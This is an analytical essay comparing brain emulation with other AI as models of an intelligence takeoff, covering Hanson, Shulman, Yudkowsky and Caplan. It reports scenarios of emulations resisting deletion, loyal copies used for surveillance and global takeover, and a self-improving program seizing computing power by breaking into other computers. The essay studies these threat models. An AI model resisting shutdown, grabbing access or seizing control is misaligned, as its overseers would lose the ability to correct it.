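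Language models complicate this argument because developers train them on an enormous record of human writing rather than designing them entirely from scratch. That writing passes on much of what people know about law, science and each other. Hanson allowed for "new frameworks to allow the transfer of most detail from old systems", and training on text arguably transfers a good deal of that detail without a brain scan.

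Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up. An emulation could recall the event or report that it had no such memory. The diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. This is a good reason to distinguish a language model from a copy of a person, but it doesn't show that a machine needs a copied memory to prove theorems or design experiments.

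### Hanson's bets and his later view

Hanson has backed his expectation with an even-odds bet against Joshua Fox. The bet comes due when machines of human level or better first control more computing power than ordinary people do. If emulations control more of it than other AI, Fox pays Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in a stock index fund has become. If other AI controls more, Hanson pays Fox. They judge borderline cases by whether the winning system is more like a copy of the connections in one person's brain or the general algorithms in AI journals. Today's language models are clearly closer to the algorithms.

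He also has a bet with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett on whether emulations will come before AI built from scratch with general human abilities. Barnett put the question to forecasters on Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and in October 2024 the 71 who had answered gave Hanson a 3% chance. A year later, the site's estimate of the chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence was 1%. These are opinions, and the forecasters may share the same mistakes, but they suggest that few people now expect emulations to come first.

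Hanson had changed his view only a little by the early 2020s. When the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that emulations were "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a blog post, Hanson defended a claim that depends less on which technology arrives first. He argued that even if ordinary software had already taken over much human work when emulations appeared, emulations would take some of it back, because they would combine the versatility of a human mind with fast, cheap hardware. He thought his book would still describe their world fairly well even if they earned only 10% of world income. He raised his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%.

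This version still requires emulations to become cheap and remain better than other software at many jobs. He expected this because he thought no single team would suddenly invent a general AI that outdid everyone else's. But AI could also overtake people through many smaller advances by many teams, leaving little work for emulations to win back when they arrived.

### Could brain research lead to other AI first?

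To make rapid progress toward emulation, neuroscientists would have to learn how neurons process signals and how synapses change with experience. AI developers could use those discoveries long before anyone had a whole brain running. The roadmap lists AI among the fields that could benefit from partial results. On this argument, a serious attempt at emulation would probably produce brain-inspired AI first.

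Defenders of emulation reply that copying takes less understanding than designing. Hanson made this point by comparing emulation to porting a program, and Sandberg and Bostrom took the same view in the roadmap. In his interview with Horgan, Hanson pointed out that people have already built working replacements for many organs they only partly understand. He also compared a brain to someone else's tangled code, which teaches a programmer little about writing good software. He doubted that inspecting emulations would even double the pace of other AI research.

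This answers the claim that emulation needs a full theory of intelligence. But Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that it needs some understanding of brain function, because researchers have to know which data to collect and how to test the result. That need looks larger now than it did in 2008. Nobody knows which biological details a faithful model can leave out, and the rules by which synapses change over hours and days are among the least understood parts of the problem. An emulated researcher would need those rules to learn anything, and they are also the part of neuroscience that developers of learning machines would most like to use.

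The dispute matters less now that developers have built language models without a detailed account of the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* includes a rough estimate that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that the dispute has little bearing on when AI arrives.

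AI may help emulation more than emulation helps AI. AI already does much of the tracing that made wiring maps so expensive, and more capable systems could design experiments and improve models of the brain. The same memo still predicts that emulation will take at least about a year after human-level AI arrives. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, engineers would have to test the method on mice, and preparing and scanning a human brain would take months more. Schons also doubts that AI can speed up every stage, because chemistry and physics limit how fast much of the work can go.

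### What the order of arrival changes

If emulations come first, other AI could arrive much sooner. Hanson gave an example in which AI needs another three centuries at the pace of progress before emulations. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries is 20 doublings. Suppose emulations arrive halfway, with ten doublings to go, and AI keeps progressing at the same rate per doubling. If the emulation economy doubles every month, the remaining progress takes ten months instead of 150 years.

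The order also determines who helps develop the second technology. In Hanson's example, emulated people, who start with human skills and can copy themselves, help develop the other AI. If AI comes first, AI systems help develop emulation, and the first emulations enter an economy where machines already do much of the thinking.

Analysis does not have to start with emulation, whichever technology arrives first. Hanson's example uses a result about emulations, the monthly doubling time, to convert economic growth into calendar dates. But he based his estimate of how much AI research remained on AI researchers' accounts of their own fields, and he could have made it without considering emulation. If AI comes first, someone forecasting the emulation economy would need to know what AI could already do and how much it cost.

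## The emulation model of takeoff and what it assumed

Emulation might still be the best model for predicting how a takeoff would go, even if other AI arrives long before any emulation. Hanson used it in "Emulations Go Foom" because it was the AI scenario he understood best, and he left out all other machine intelligence. Shulman's reply turned part of the scenario into an equation that works just as well for AI not copied from a brain, provided the AI can do a researcher's whole job. Several of the debaters' conclusions about wages, loyalty and power are harder to apply to such AI, because they depend on what people are like.

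### From the first emulation to a faster economy

Hanson began with investors. An emulation that costs more to run than a human worker earns has little direct value, but he thought exclusive rights to one that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. A project with a 1% chance of success might then be worth a trillion dollars to society. He doubted that anyone who controlled a trillion dollars would believe this, because so many clever-looking people make wild claims. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars.

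Most projects would fail within a decade, since few investors tolerate losses for longer. Each project would first aim for as much accuracy as it could afford, until one had an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. News of this success would draw enormous investment to the race. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

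The leader's engineers would then try to make its emulation cheaper by taking shortcuts in the software, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected them to reduce the cost by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, but further savings would then quickly become hard to find.

A project would start selling emulations when, adjusted for speed, they cost much less than the wage in some profession whose members it could scan. Selling would increase the risk of leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. Regulators might take months or years to approve the product, and customers would need time to reorganize their work around it. The first group to build an emulation might not be the first to sell one.

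Hanson expected many winners mainly because he thought innovations would leak to competitors. In his view, humans gained a vast lead over other animals because chimpanzees had no way to pick up the innovations in human brains. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because other people could copy them. He expected emulation projects to leak in the same way, so a leading country might at most dominate the world as Britain once did.

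In the last step, emulations speed up the whole economy. Firms could make as many workers as they needed and assign the fastest to urgent problems, such as designing better computer chips and making emulations cheaper. Hanson expected growth to settle at a new, faster rate, as it had after farming and industry arrived. Within a few years, the economy might move to a still faster rate or reach the ultimate limits to growth.

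The economist James Miller described a slower start in his guest post "Billion Dollar Bots". A group with $300 million might get the use of about $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours by renting off-peak computing power instead of buying a computer. That could be enough to prove that an emulation worked, even if it took ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Nobody would employ such a slow and expensive worker, but everyone would expect cheap ones to follow. Miller feared that governments would start racing each other years before emulations did much useful work.

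In both versions, the important date is when an emulation becomes cheaper than a person. There is a single such date because an emulation is a complete worker from the start, and only its price has to change.

### Shulman's equation

Shulman took up the story just after that date. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he pointed out that the project could now run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than it would pay to hire someone. It could also run the copy at high speed while it studied an unfamiliar subject, and then duplicate the newly trained engineer many times. The supply of human experts would no longer limit progress, but the supply of computing hardware would. He defined three quantities:

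- The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of standardized researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation design.
- The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project has, in generic units.
- The efficiency level, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The number of emulated researchers at work is h times e, so they add h times e researcher-years to the stock each year. Efficiency depends on how much research the project has done, which makes e a function of s. With h fixed in the short run, the stock grows according to

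ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman wrote that steady doubling would require "a very specific function of s", and a different one for each value of h. Improvement would become very slow with much less hardware and explode immediately with ten times as much. Shulman gave no numbers, and one reader of the post asked if anyone could explain the passage using equations.

Suppose the project needed 5,000 researcher-years to get this far, and that it has 1,000 units of hardware, each of which can run one emulated researcher. Suppose also that efficiency follows the rule

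e = (s/5,000)<sup>ρ</sup>

where ρ is the returns to research effort. Each time s doubles, e doubles ρ times. If ρ is 1, twice as much research lets each unit of hardware run two researchers, and if ρ is 2, it lets each unit run four.

Without feedback, the workforce would stay at 1,000 no matter how much it learned. The stock would take five years to double from 5,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, and another ten to double again.

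If ρ is 1, the equation becomes ds/dt = 0.2s, which is exponential growth. The stock doubles every 3.5 years as long as the assumptions hold. With ten times the hardware, the equation is ds/dt = 2s and the stock doubles every 0.35 years, or about four months.

If ρ is 2, the solution is s = 5,000/(1 − t/5), where t is time in years. As t approaches 5, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and s grows without limit. No project could do an infinite amount of research in five years, so the model must break down before then, perhaps because the software reaches a physical limit or because the project runs short of something other than researchers.

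The table shows how long each doubling of s takes with 1,000 units of hardware. It includes a case with lower returns, in which growth continues but keeps slowing.

| Returns to research effort (ρ) | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 years | 5.9 years | 8.3 years |
| 1 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 0.6 years |

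Multiplying the hardware by ten divides every number in the table by ten. Shulman's claim about hardware therefore needs a qualification, at least when efficiency follows a rule of this form. More hardware makes everything happen sooner, but it can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth, because ρ determines whether growth slows or accelerates.

More hardware can still increase speed enormously. Shulman thought a government could give the project a large fraction of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies. In the example with ρ equal to 1, a thousand times more hardware would raise the initial workforce to a million and make the stock double about every 30 hours. Engineers could hardly test a redesigned mind that fast, so something the equation leaves out would almost certainly limit progress at this pace.

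Shulman also gave a reason to expect rapid progress at this point. Just before emulations became cheaper than people, a few thousand human researchers would still have been making substantial progress in lowering their cost. A workforce thousands of times larger should then achieve much more, even with diminishing returns. But Hanson expected engineers to find the easy savings first. If he was right, ρ might start high and fall well below 1 as research continued, and the explosion would fade. The equation is consistent with both expectations, and neither Hanson nor Shulman had data to settle the question.

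### Replacing the emulated researcher

Shulman's equation does not refer to a brain. If s is the number of researcher-years spent on improving AI, and e is the number of AI researchers that one unit of hardware can run, then s still grows at h × e(s), and the same starting numbers produce the same doubling times. The equation is a special case of the feedback equations that other analysts write for AI without mentioning emulation.

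The substitution works only if the AI can do the whole job, as an emulation of a working engineer can by definition. If an AI system writes code but its human colleagues choose every experiment, a thousand copies of it are not equivalent to a thousand researchers, and e no longer has a clear value.

Emulation also simplifies the model by holding ability fixed. In Hanson's scenario, better emulation software mainly makes the same engineer cheaper to run, which a single number can capture. AI research can also produce systems with better ideas than their predecessors. To fit them into the equation, an analyst has to decide how many ordinary researchers one very good researcher is worth. The word "standardized" in Shulman's definition of s hides this problem. The problem would also arise for emulations if engineers learned to make them more intelligent.

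Yudkowsky, who counted emulations as modified humans, thought the two cases differed more deeply. He wrote that emulations would resent exploitation and might slowly go insane, and that modifying their brains would not be easy without superhuman intelligence. He was also skeptical of the easy efficiency gains Hanson expected. Suggesting that engineers could emulate a whole bird, he wrote, was a much weaker claim than suggesting they could make the emulated bird several orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding how it worked. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably be far more detailed than necessary, so the early gains would be relative to a wasteful starting point.

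In Shulman's equation, this dispute is about e(s). Hanson's answer suggests large early gains from removing unnecessary detail. Those gains would be specific to emulation, since an AI system that programmers had built or trained would have no brain biology to strip out. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to come mostly from AI rewriting its own "brainware", which he thought would be much harder for emulations. Someone who had fully worked out the emulation case would therefore know which equation to use for AI but would still have to estimate ρ from evidence about AI.

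The two cases could also merge. Shulman asked Hanson when hand-coded AI would enter his scenario. Shulman imagined emulated researchers who could fit a hundred years of study into eight hours, then split into a million copies that each worked a thousand times faster than a person. He thought they might well build a superhuman AI within a month, helped by experiments on working copies of human minds.

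### Whether a leading project could dominate

Shulman expected the first project with affordable emulations to use them to pull further ahead. Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion" because he thought Shulman had overlooked opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by using a thing one way instead of another.

Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20 an hour to run and the leading project can rent her out for $100. If the leader uses her for its own research, it gives up $100 an hour in rent. A rival that rents her also pays $100. The leader profits from renting her out, but an hour of her research costs both projects $100.

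Yudkowsky objected that the leader gets its researchers "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage would compound. Hanson replied that if buying from yourself were such an advantage, firms would join large cooperatives and buy everything from each other at wholesale prices. He wrote that in practice, most conglomerates become more efficient when they split into smaller firms.

Shulman answered that the leader might refuse to sell. Intellectual property is hard to protect, so a project that sold its emulations would probably lose sole control of the design, and competition would then destroy most of its profits. The project could make the design far more valuable by keeping it secret and improving it before selling. Meanwhile, its rivals would have to hire people. If a human engineer also costs $100 an hour, the leader would get five times as much research for its money.

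Secrecy would make it harder to pay for hardware, though Shulman thought the project could still do it. Sped-up emulations could write books, music and computer games, which the project would sell online without saying who made them. The project could also approach a few dozen billionaires and executives who controlled server farms. Miller pointed out that a rival could raise money too, as long as investors expected it to make a profit eventually. Shulman accepted this only if lenders could count on repayment and the government would not seize the technology. He thought it absurd to expect a government that understood emulation to leave it in private hands.

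Hanson's objection is correct if rivals can rent emulations at the market price, and Shulman's answer is correct if the leader can keep them to itself. Their disagreement is then about how much a project could gain before its rivals caught up. The earlier example gives a rough idea. If ρ is 1 and both projects have 1,000 units of hardware, a project with a one-year lead runs its researchers about 22% more efficiently than its rival. With 10,000 units each, the same lead makes it 7.4 times as efficient. If ρ is 2 and each has 1,000 units, the leader is 56% more efficient after its first year and four times as efficient by the end of its fourth.

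These calculations apply equally to firms with AI researchers, because they don't depend on how the researchers think or feel. But Hanson's estimate that the lead would be about a year did rely on emulation. He expected the projects to use similar methods, so one could easily adopt another's discoveries. He conceded that if there were many very different approaches, rivals would have to retool before they could copy the winner.

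Yudkowsky had raised a similar point a few days earlier. Hanson had listed factors that help one competitor outperform the rest, such as unequal resources, a few crucial design choices and a lack of leaks. Yudkowsky proposed adding "structure variance", meaning that competitors with more varied designs will differ more in their results. AI systems can differ more from each other than emulations can, since all emulations share the design of the human brain.

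He also doubted that innovations would keep spreading to humans, because a person can copy a neighbor's plow but can't install an improved algorithm in their own cortex. Hanson called this the key point and said he was still waiting for a clear argument for it. He asked why one AI's discoveries would not spread to other AIs, even if people could not use them, and why that AI would prefer war to trade. The answers depend on how similar AI systems are and how well their developers keep secrets. The emulation model provides them only for machines built on the brain's design.

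### Whether copies stay loyal to each other

Shulman had another reason to think that one project could dominate, and it depended much more on human nature. He imagined a country that develops emulation in secret and scans only people with high intelligence, relevant skills and proven loyalty. It tests the copies exhaustively, resets them regularly to an earlier saved state, and checks whether anything they learn changes their motives. Some copies control military robots and others watch the population, while the rest do research at very high speed. He suggested that within days the copies could begin extending their control to the rest of the planet.

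Hanson thought firms would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power, and that people chosen this way were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He pointed out that twins fight and that ideologues split into factions. Engineers might learn to change human nature, but this would take time.

Shulman responded the next day with a dilemma in his post "'Evicting' Brain Emulations". Suppose a server farm runs millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all experts in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, can now do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and the owner is about to delete them all. They might accept this, or resist and seek allies among the many other emulations who expect to be deleted too. If they resist, the human owners could lose their wealth. If owners can make whole populations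 of emulations accept deletion, a government could presumably use the same control to build an obedient army.

Two years later, Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, worked out how such loyalty might spread. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. Its main economic advantage comes from copying workers at their best. Human productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. A superorganism could save an emulation at its peak, make a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks shorter than about an hour.

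A superorganism could also train copies of the same worker in thousands of different ways, keep those that performed best and delete the rest. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid ordinary emulations for the computers they needed to survive. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would tend to take over unless some global authority prevented it.

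Large numbers of emulations would have to be willing to die, and Shulman offered some evidence that a few people might be. More than a third of philosophers in one survey accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Someone who held that view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as another copy carried on. A project would need only a few such people, because it could copy them any number of times.

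He used war to show how much this willingness could matter. Suppose one country can destroy another with a first strike but will lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its dead members from saved copies once it had built new hardware. Shulman also thought rival powers could benefit from loyal copies by using joint teams of them to inspect each other's territory and enforce treaties.

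Hanson replied in his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that both evolution and human organizations produce strongly shared values at small scales, such as within a body or a team, but much weaker ones across a species or nation. Keeping values aligned seems to get harder as a group grows. Resetting every copy to the same saved state would also hold back innovation. Copies that worked on different tasks would learn different things, and there might be no easy way to merge what they had learned into one mind.

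He thought contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same cooperation more easily. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Owners would still need to select people who would accept such a deal peacefully, but the deal would require much less of them than devotion to a superorganism. He expected copies of one highly trained worker to coordinate somewhat better than strangers do, but saw no reason for that cooperation to extend to a whole civilization.

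Hanson's objection about learning is a good one for research in particular, because researchers who forget everything at the end of each task cannot build on each other's failures. Shulman allowed for saving a new copy after a worker had learned something useful, but each new copy would bring back some risk that the worker's values had changed. The size of that risk for humans is at least partly a question for psychology.

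The behavior of twins and loyal soldiers is poor evidence about AI systems that are not brain emulations. Copies of such a system may begin with identical aims, as copies of a person would, but those aims need not include a wish to survive or any resentment at being replaced. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) similarly argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many moral intuitions and practices depend on assumptions about human nature that digital minds may not satisfy. To learn whether copies of an AI system would cooperate with each other or with their owners, an analyst has to study that system.

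### Wages and competition in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, describes the society that might follow if emulations ("ems") came before other human-level AI. In his summary, ems crowd into a few dense, hot cities and mostly live and work in virtual reality. Employers usually copy whole teams together. Most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task, and most are near their peak productivity, at a subjective age of 50 or more. Ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins, supported by their investments.

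Ems earn little because firms can copy them so easily. Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show that the em population can grow so large that wages fall close to subsistence. For example, if an em earns $50 an hour and its hardware rents for $5, a firm profits by making another. Firms keep making copies until the falling wage meets the rising price of hardware, and from then on an em earns barely enough to pay for the computer it runs on.

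The same process would push down the price of any work that an AI system could do as well as a person, whether or not the system resembled a human. However, the conclusions about working hours, retirement and teams of friends require workers with human needs and habits.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued that even ems would be much less like ordinary people than Hanson supposed. In a long criticism on Econlib in June 2016, he noted that Hanson expected firms to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of humans. He asked why firms would not choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Ems would then differ little from other AI. In a shorter assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan dismissed talk of ems' love lives and religion as silly.

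In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reported asking Caplan to estimate how accurate *The Age of Em* was, given its assumptions. Caplan answered that if firms copied robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of the details were wrong. Hanson didn't think the docility of ems (brain emulations) mattered much for most of the book. After reading up on the economics of slavery, he wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still could not find a rationale for the claim that all ems would be slaves, let alone slaves without human-like personalities.

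Caplan reasoned that most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them, and that humans would initially decide whom to copy and under what conditions. He added in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves make more money for their owners, who don't have to spend resources frightening them into obedience. This is plausible for routine work, but the most obedient engineer may not be the best at inventing a cheaper emulation, and in a competitive market a small difference in skill could outweigh the cost of managing someone difficult.

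If Caplan is right, the emulation model loses part of its appeal. Analysts were supposed to already understand how the workers would behave, but they would first have to know which unusual people the firms had selected. This would have little effect on Shulman's equation, because a working engineer counts as one researcher whether docile or rebellious.

Personality matters much more for whether humans would keep their wealth. Hanson hoped that ems would treat humans as people today treat retirees, whom nobody robs on a large scale because everyone relies on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replied that ems would experience thousands of years in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had just a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be around 40% per human year. This implies about 100 generations per human year and assumes that the risk stays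 the same however many generations pass without trouble. Caplan thought the danger would disappear if ems were as robot-like as he expected, so he hoped that the age of em would come, though he considered it astronomically unlikely.

His harshest criticism was of the forecast that the world economy would double every month. He called it Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. Hanson had based part of the forecast on machines that make copies of themselves. Existing 3D printers could print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could reproduce itself in about a week if machines could make the other half as quickly, or in about five weeks if that half took ten times as long. When a reader asked what a rapidly doubling economy would produce, Hanson said it would mostly make what ems need to subsist, such as computers,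 energy and cooling.

Caplan objected that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow this growth, including zoning laws, natural resources and any crucial task that ems did badly and humans had to finish at their usual pace. His objection and the printer calculation also apply to growth driven by other kinds of AI, since neither depends on who operates the printers.

Hanson's other argument for monthly doubling, a forecast from earlier changes in economic growth, does not depend on ems. He called it a weak clue but one of the few concrete ones available. Caplan gave it almost no weight.

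## Choosing what to compare a takeoff with

Hanson based his forecast on earlier changes in economic growth, assuming that the next change would resemble the arrival of farming and of industry. Yudkowsky thought a machine able to redesign itself would resemble neither. To estimate the speed of a takeoff from history, one has to decide which past events are similar to it, and in what respects. In November 2008, a few days before they turned to emulation, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how to make that choice.

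### What makes two events similar

Hanson's post "Abstraction, Not Analogy", reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, uses a hammer to explain his method. An abstraction describes a thing by some of its features and ignores the rest. To calculate how much energy a hammer delivers, we need its length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils. To judge how hard it is to carry around, we need its volume and mass. To judge it as a wall decoration, we look at its texture and color. A mask with the same texture and color is therefore a good comparison for a decorator, but it doesn't help a carpenter packing a tool kit.

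Hanson concluded that whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on the question. For the creation of machine minds, he chose the features that economists use to study innovation and growth. On those features, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry looked alike to him.

Yudkowsky replied the next day, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, that we can't pick the right features without some idea of what causes what. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume or mass but is very awkward to carry in a tool kit, and we realize that shape matters too when we picture someone trying to pack it. He also compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We could observe that hemlock has killed other people, or we could work out from chemistry how it affects the connection between nerves and muscles. The chemical prediction would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock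 before. Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson had grouped brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together only because growth had sped up in the earlier cases. He thought that calling them all "singularities" came close to assuming the conclusion.

Hanson answered that his categories came from research on economic growth, which thousands of people had checked against data over decades, and so were not an arbitrary list of events.

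Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are often the best guide, especially when people are too optimistic about their own plans. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, one speaker says that if many people sleep for eight hours, the next person probably will too, but that we should be less confident about a cat. The other speaker asks whether the manager of a late software project could claim that it differs from other projects as much as a cat differs from a human. The first calls such managers fools. That is a fair answer about software, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether AI is similar enough to past cases for them to be a good guide.

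Yudkowsky decided whether to extend a pattern by asking whether its causes would stay the same. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had held for decades, and he had no objection to extending it from 2008 to 2015. But the engineers behind that trend had been thinking at human speed. If machines that thought a million times faster took over the engineering, he expected progress to speed up, though he refused to say by how much.

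### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's own comparison begins with a long record of world output. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, divides human history into three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | not given | 9 |
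| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 |

The figure for foraging comes from estimates that the population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over 2 million years. For the past 7,000 years, Hanson used a series by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, and for 1950 to 2003 he used one by Angus Maddison. DeLong had to estimate ancient output mostly from population. This is reasonable as long as most people lived close to subsistence, because higher output would then support more people instead of making each person richer.

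Hanson projected the next mode by assuming that it would speed up growth by about as much as the last two did. If the speed-up is 60-fold, as in the step from farming to industry, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to three months, and the economy would grow 16-fold in a year. If it is 250-fold, as in the step from foraging to farming, the doubling time would fall to about three weeks.

However, the article gives the range as "a week to a month". The difference probably comes from Hanson's earlier statistical work. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted several curves to 54 estimates of world output. In the one he preferred, the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, although output still takes about 15 years to double because the change from farming to industry is slow and unfinished. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 gives about five and a half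 weeks, and dividing it by 250 gives about nine days, close to the published range.

Hanson also estimated when the change might come. If the industrial mode lasts as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode is already overdue. The growth of animal brains before humans, which he treated as a possible earlier mode, lasted 16 doublings. If the industrial mode lasts as many, the next change would come by about 2075. If that change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth.

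These calculations use only growth rates and the assumption that the next change will resemble the last two. They don't involve brain scans, emulations or any other kind of machine.

### How much the projection can bear

The assumption rests on the two speed-ups between the three modes, and two cases are weak evidence of how much a third might differ from them. Hanson could add the change from growing animal brains to growing human populations, but that compares brain size with population size. Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, and Hanson put the chance of it failing at between a quarter and a half.

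The result also depends on how the curves are fitted. In June 1998, Hanson announced an early version of the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) and projected a new doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000, his preferred model gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate". The range is narrow because the speed-ups in that model are similar to each other. Another model in the 2000 paper fits the data almost as well but gives about 18 days to four years.

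Recent growth shows no move toward a doubling time of 6.3 years. According to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), world output in 2019 was twice its 2000 level, so the latest doubling took 19 years. One slow doubling doesn't refute a model that allows for a very long transition, but it makes 15 years a safer starting point than 6.3. A 60-fold speed-up from 19 years would give a doubling time of nearly four months.

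The ancient data are a more serious problem. Ben Garfinkel reviewed them in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and discussed his findings with Roodman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano thought much of the data was essentially made up, sometimes using the compilers' own ideas about how populations grow. For example, standard estimates show faster growth between the years 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before. If the estimate for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, that difference could disappear, and the real error may well be larger.

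With data this poor, the same history can support a different pattern. Instead of a few sudden jumps, growth may have accelerated continuously as the economy got larger. Roodman describes this with the equation

growth rate = s × y<sup>B</sup>

where y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster, and output would eventually become infinite if nothing intervened. Roodman estimated that B had been about 0.55 since 10,000 BC, which means that each time the economy doubled, its growth rate rose by almost half.

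Hanson had tried a simple curve of this kind and found that it missed the data by 10% on average, compared with less than 2% for his growth modes. The curve also predicted infinite output in 2004. But his growth modes have more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. Roodman's version allows for random shocks, but output in 1820 was still higher than it led him to expect. He concluded that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He also pointed out that choosing between the two patterns does not settle whether growth could explode. If Hanson's next mode doubled the economy every few days or weeks, another mode might follow within days.

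Roodman's main complaint was that he had seen no simple theory that produces sudden jumps in growth. Hanson had suggested that a new growth mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density. Christiano offered a simpler explanation for farming. Total food is the food people find plus the food they make. If only the food they make is growing quickly, it has little effect on the total while it is small, but it eventually makes up most of it. On this account, the faster process should be visible for some time before it changes the growth of the whole economy.

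A future change must have a cause other than people having more children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that output could hardly double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without a radical change in fertility, unless machines can replace human labor. Hanson reached a similar conclusion by elimination. Most sectors, including farming, energy and transport, are each too small a part of a rich economy for improving one to speed up the whole, but about two-thirds of income goes to wages, so he looked for a technology that could replace human workers.

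Emulation was his leading candidate, but he also wrote that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as people would be enough. His explanation therefore requires a machine worker with a very wide range of abilities, but not necessarily an emulation.

### Yudkowsky's account of search

Yudkowsky compared events by how they changed the search for better designs. He called anything that reliably finds good designs among a vast number of bad ones an optimization process. If we jumbled the atoms of a car at random, we would almost never get another vehicle. Evolution and human engineers both produce things that are just as improbable. He thought that the speed of such a process depended on three quantities:

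- Resources are what the process has to search with, such as the number of animals in a population or the amount of computing power.
- Efficiency is how much useful searching it gets out of those resources.
- Slope is how many better designs there are near the current one, and how much better they are.

Farming increased the resources available for human invention, since it supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, even if poor diets made each of them think slightly worse. The first cells mostly opened up many new designs for evolution to find, because chemicals enclosed together could specialize and divide up the work. Sexual reproduction changed how evolution searched, by letting it combine genes from two parents. Such changes to the search process have been rare, but an AI that could redesign its own way of thinking would make them routinely, and each one would help it find the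 next.

Yudkowsky also expected resources to increase suddenly. A program that was slowly improving itself might gain ten thousand times as much computing power by renting or breaking into other computers. Even if this made its search only ten times faster, every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware. He compared this to a uranium pile, where adding more uranium can start a chain reaction even though each atom behaves as before.

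All three quantities can describe evolution, a research laboratory or a computer program, so this account doesn't need emulation either. It gives no doubling time, but Yudkowsky said it ruled out some outcomes. He did not expect an AI to improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. He also did not expect programmers to push an AI steadily past the smartest humans without the AI ever learning to understand and redesign itself. He accepted that they might bring one smoothly up to average human ability, but he thought this less likely and said it would count against him to some degree. Language models have so far developed more like this than like a program that rewrites itself from a poor start, since their developers made them more capable, mostly with more computing power and better training.

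### Hanson's demand for evidence

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's account against history. He reasoned that if changes to the search process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with the start of human culture, and much smaller ones with writing and science. Yet foraging, farming and industry each brought a speed-up of similar size. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking had earlier appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution.

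Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict growth rates, which are a poor measure of how well a search is going. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy. It will replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, there will be fewer wolves even though evolution has found a better design.

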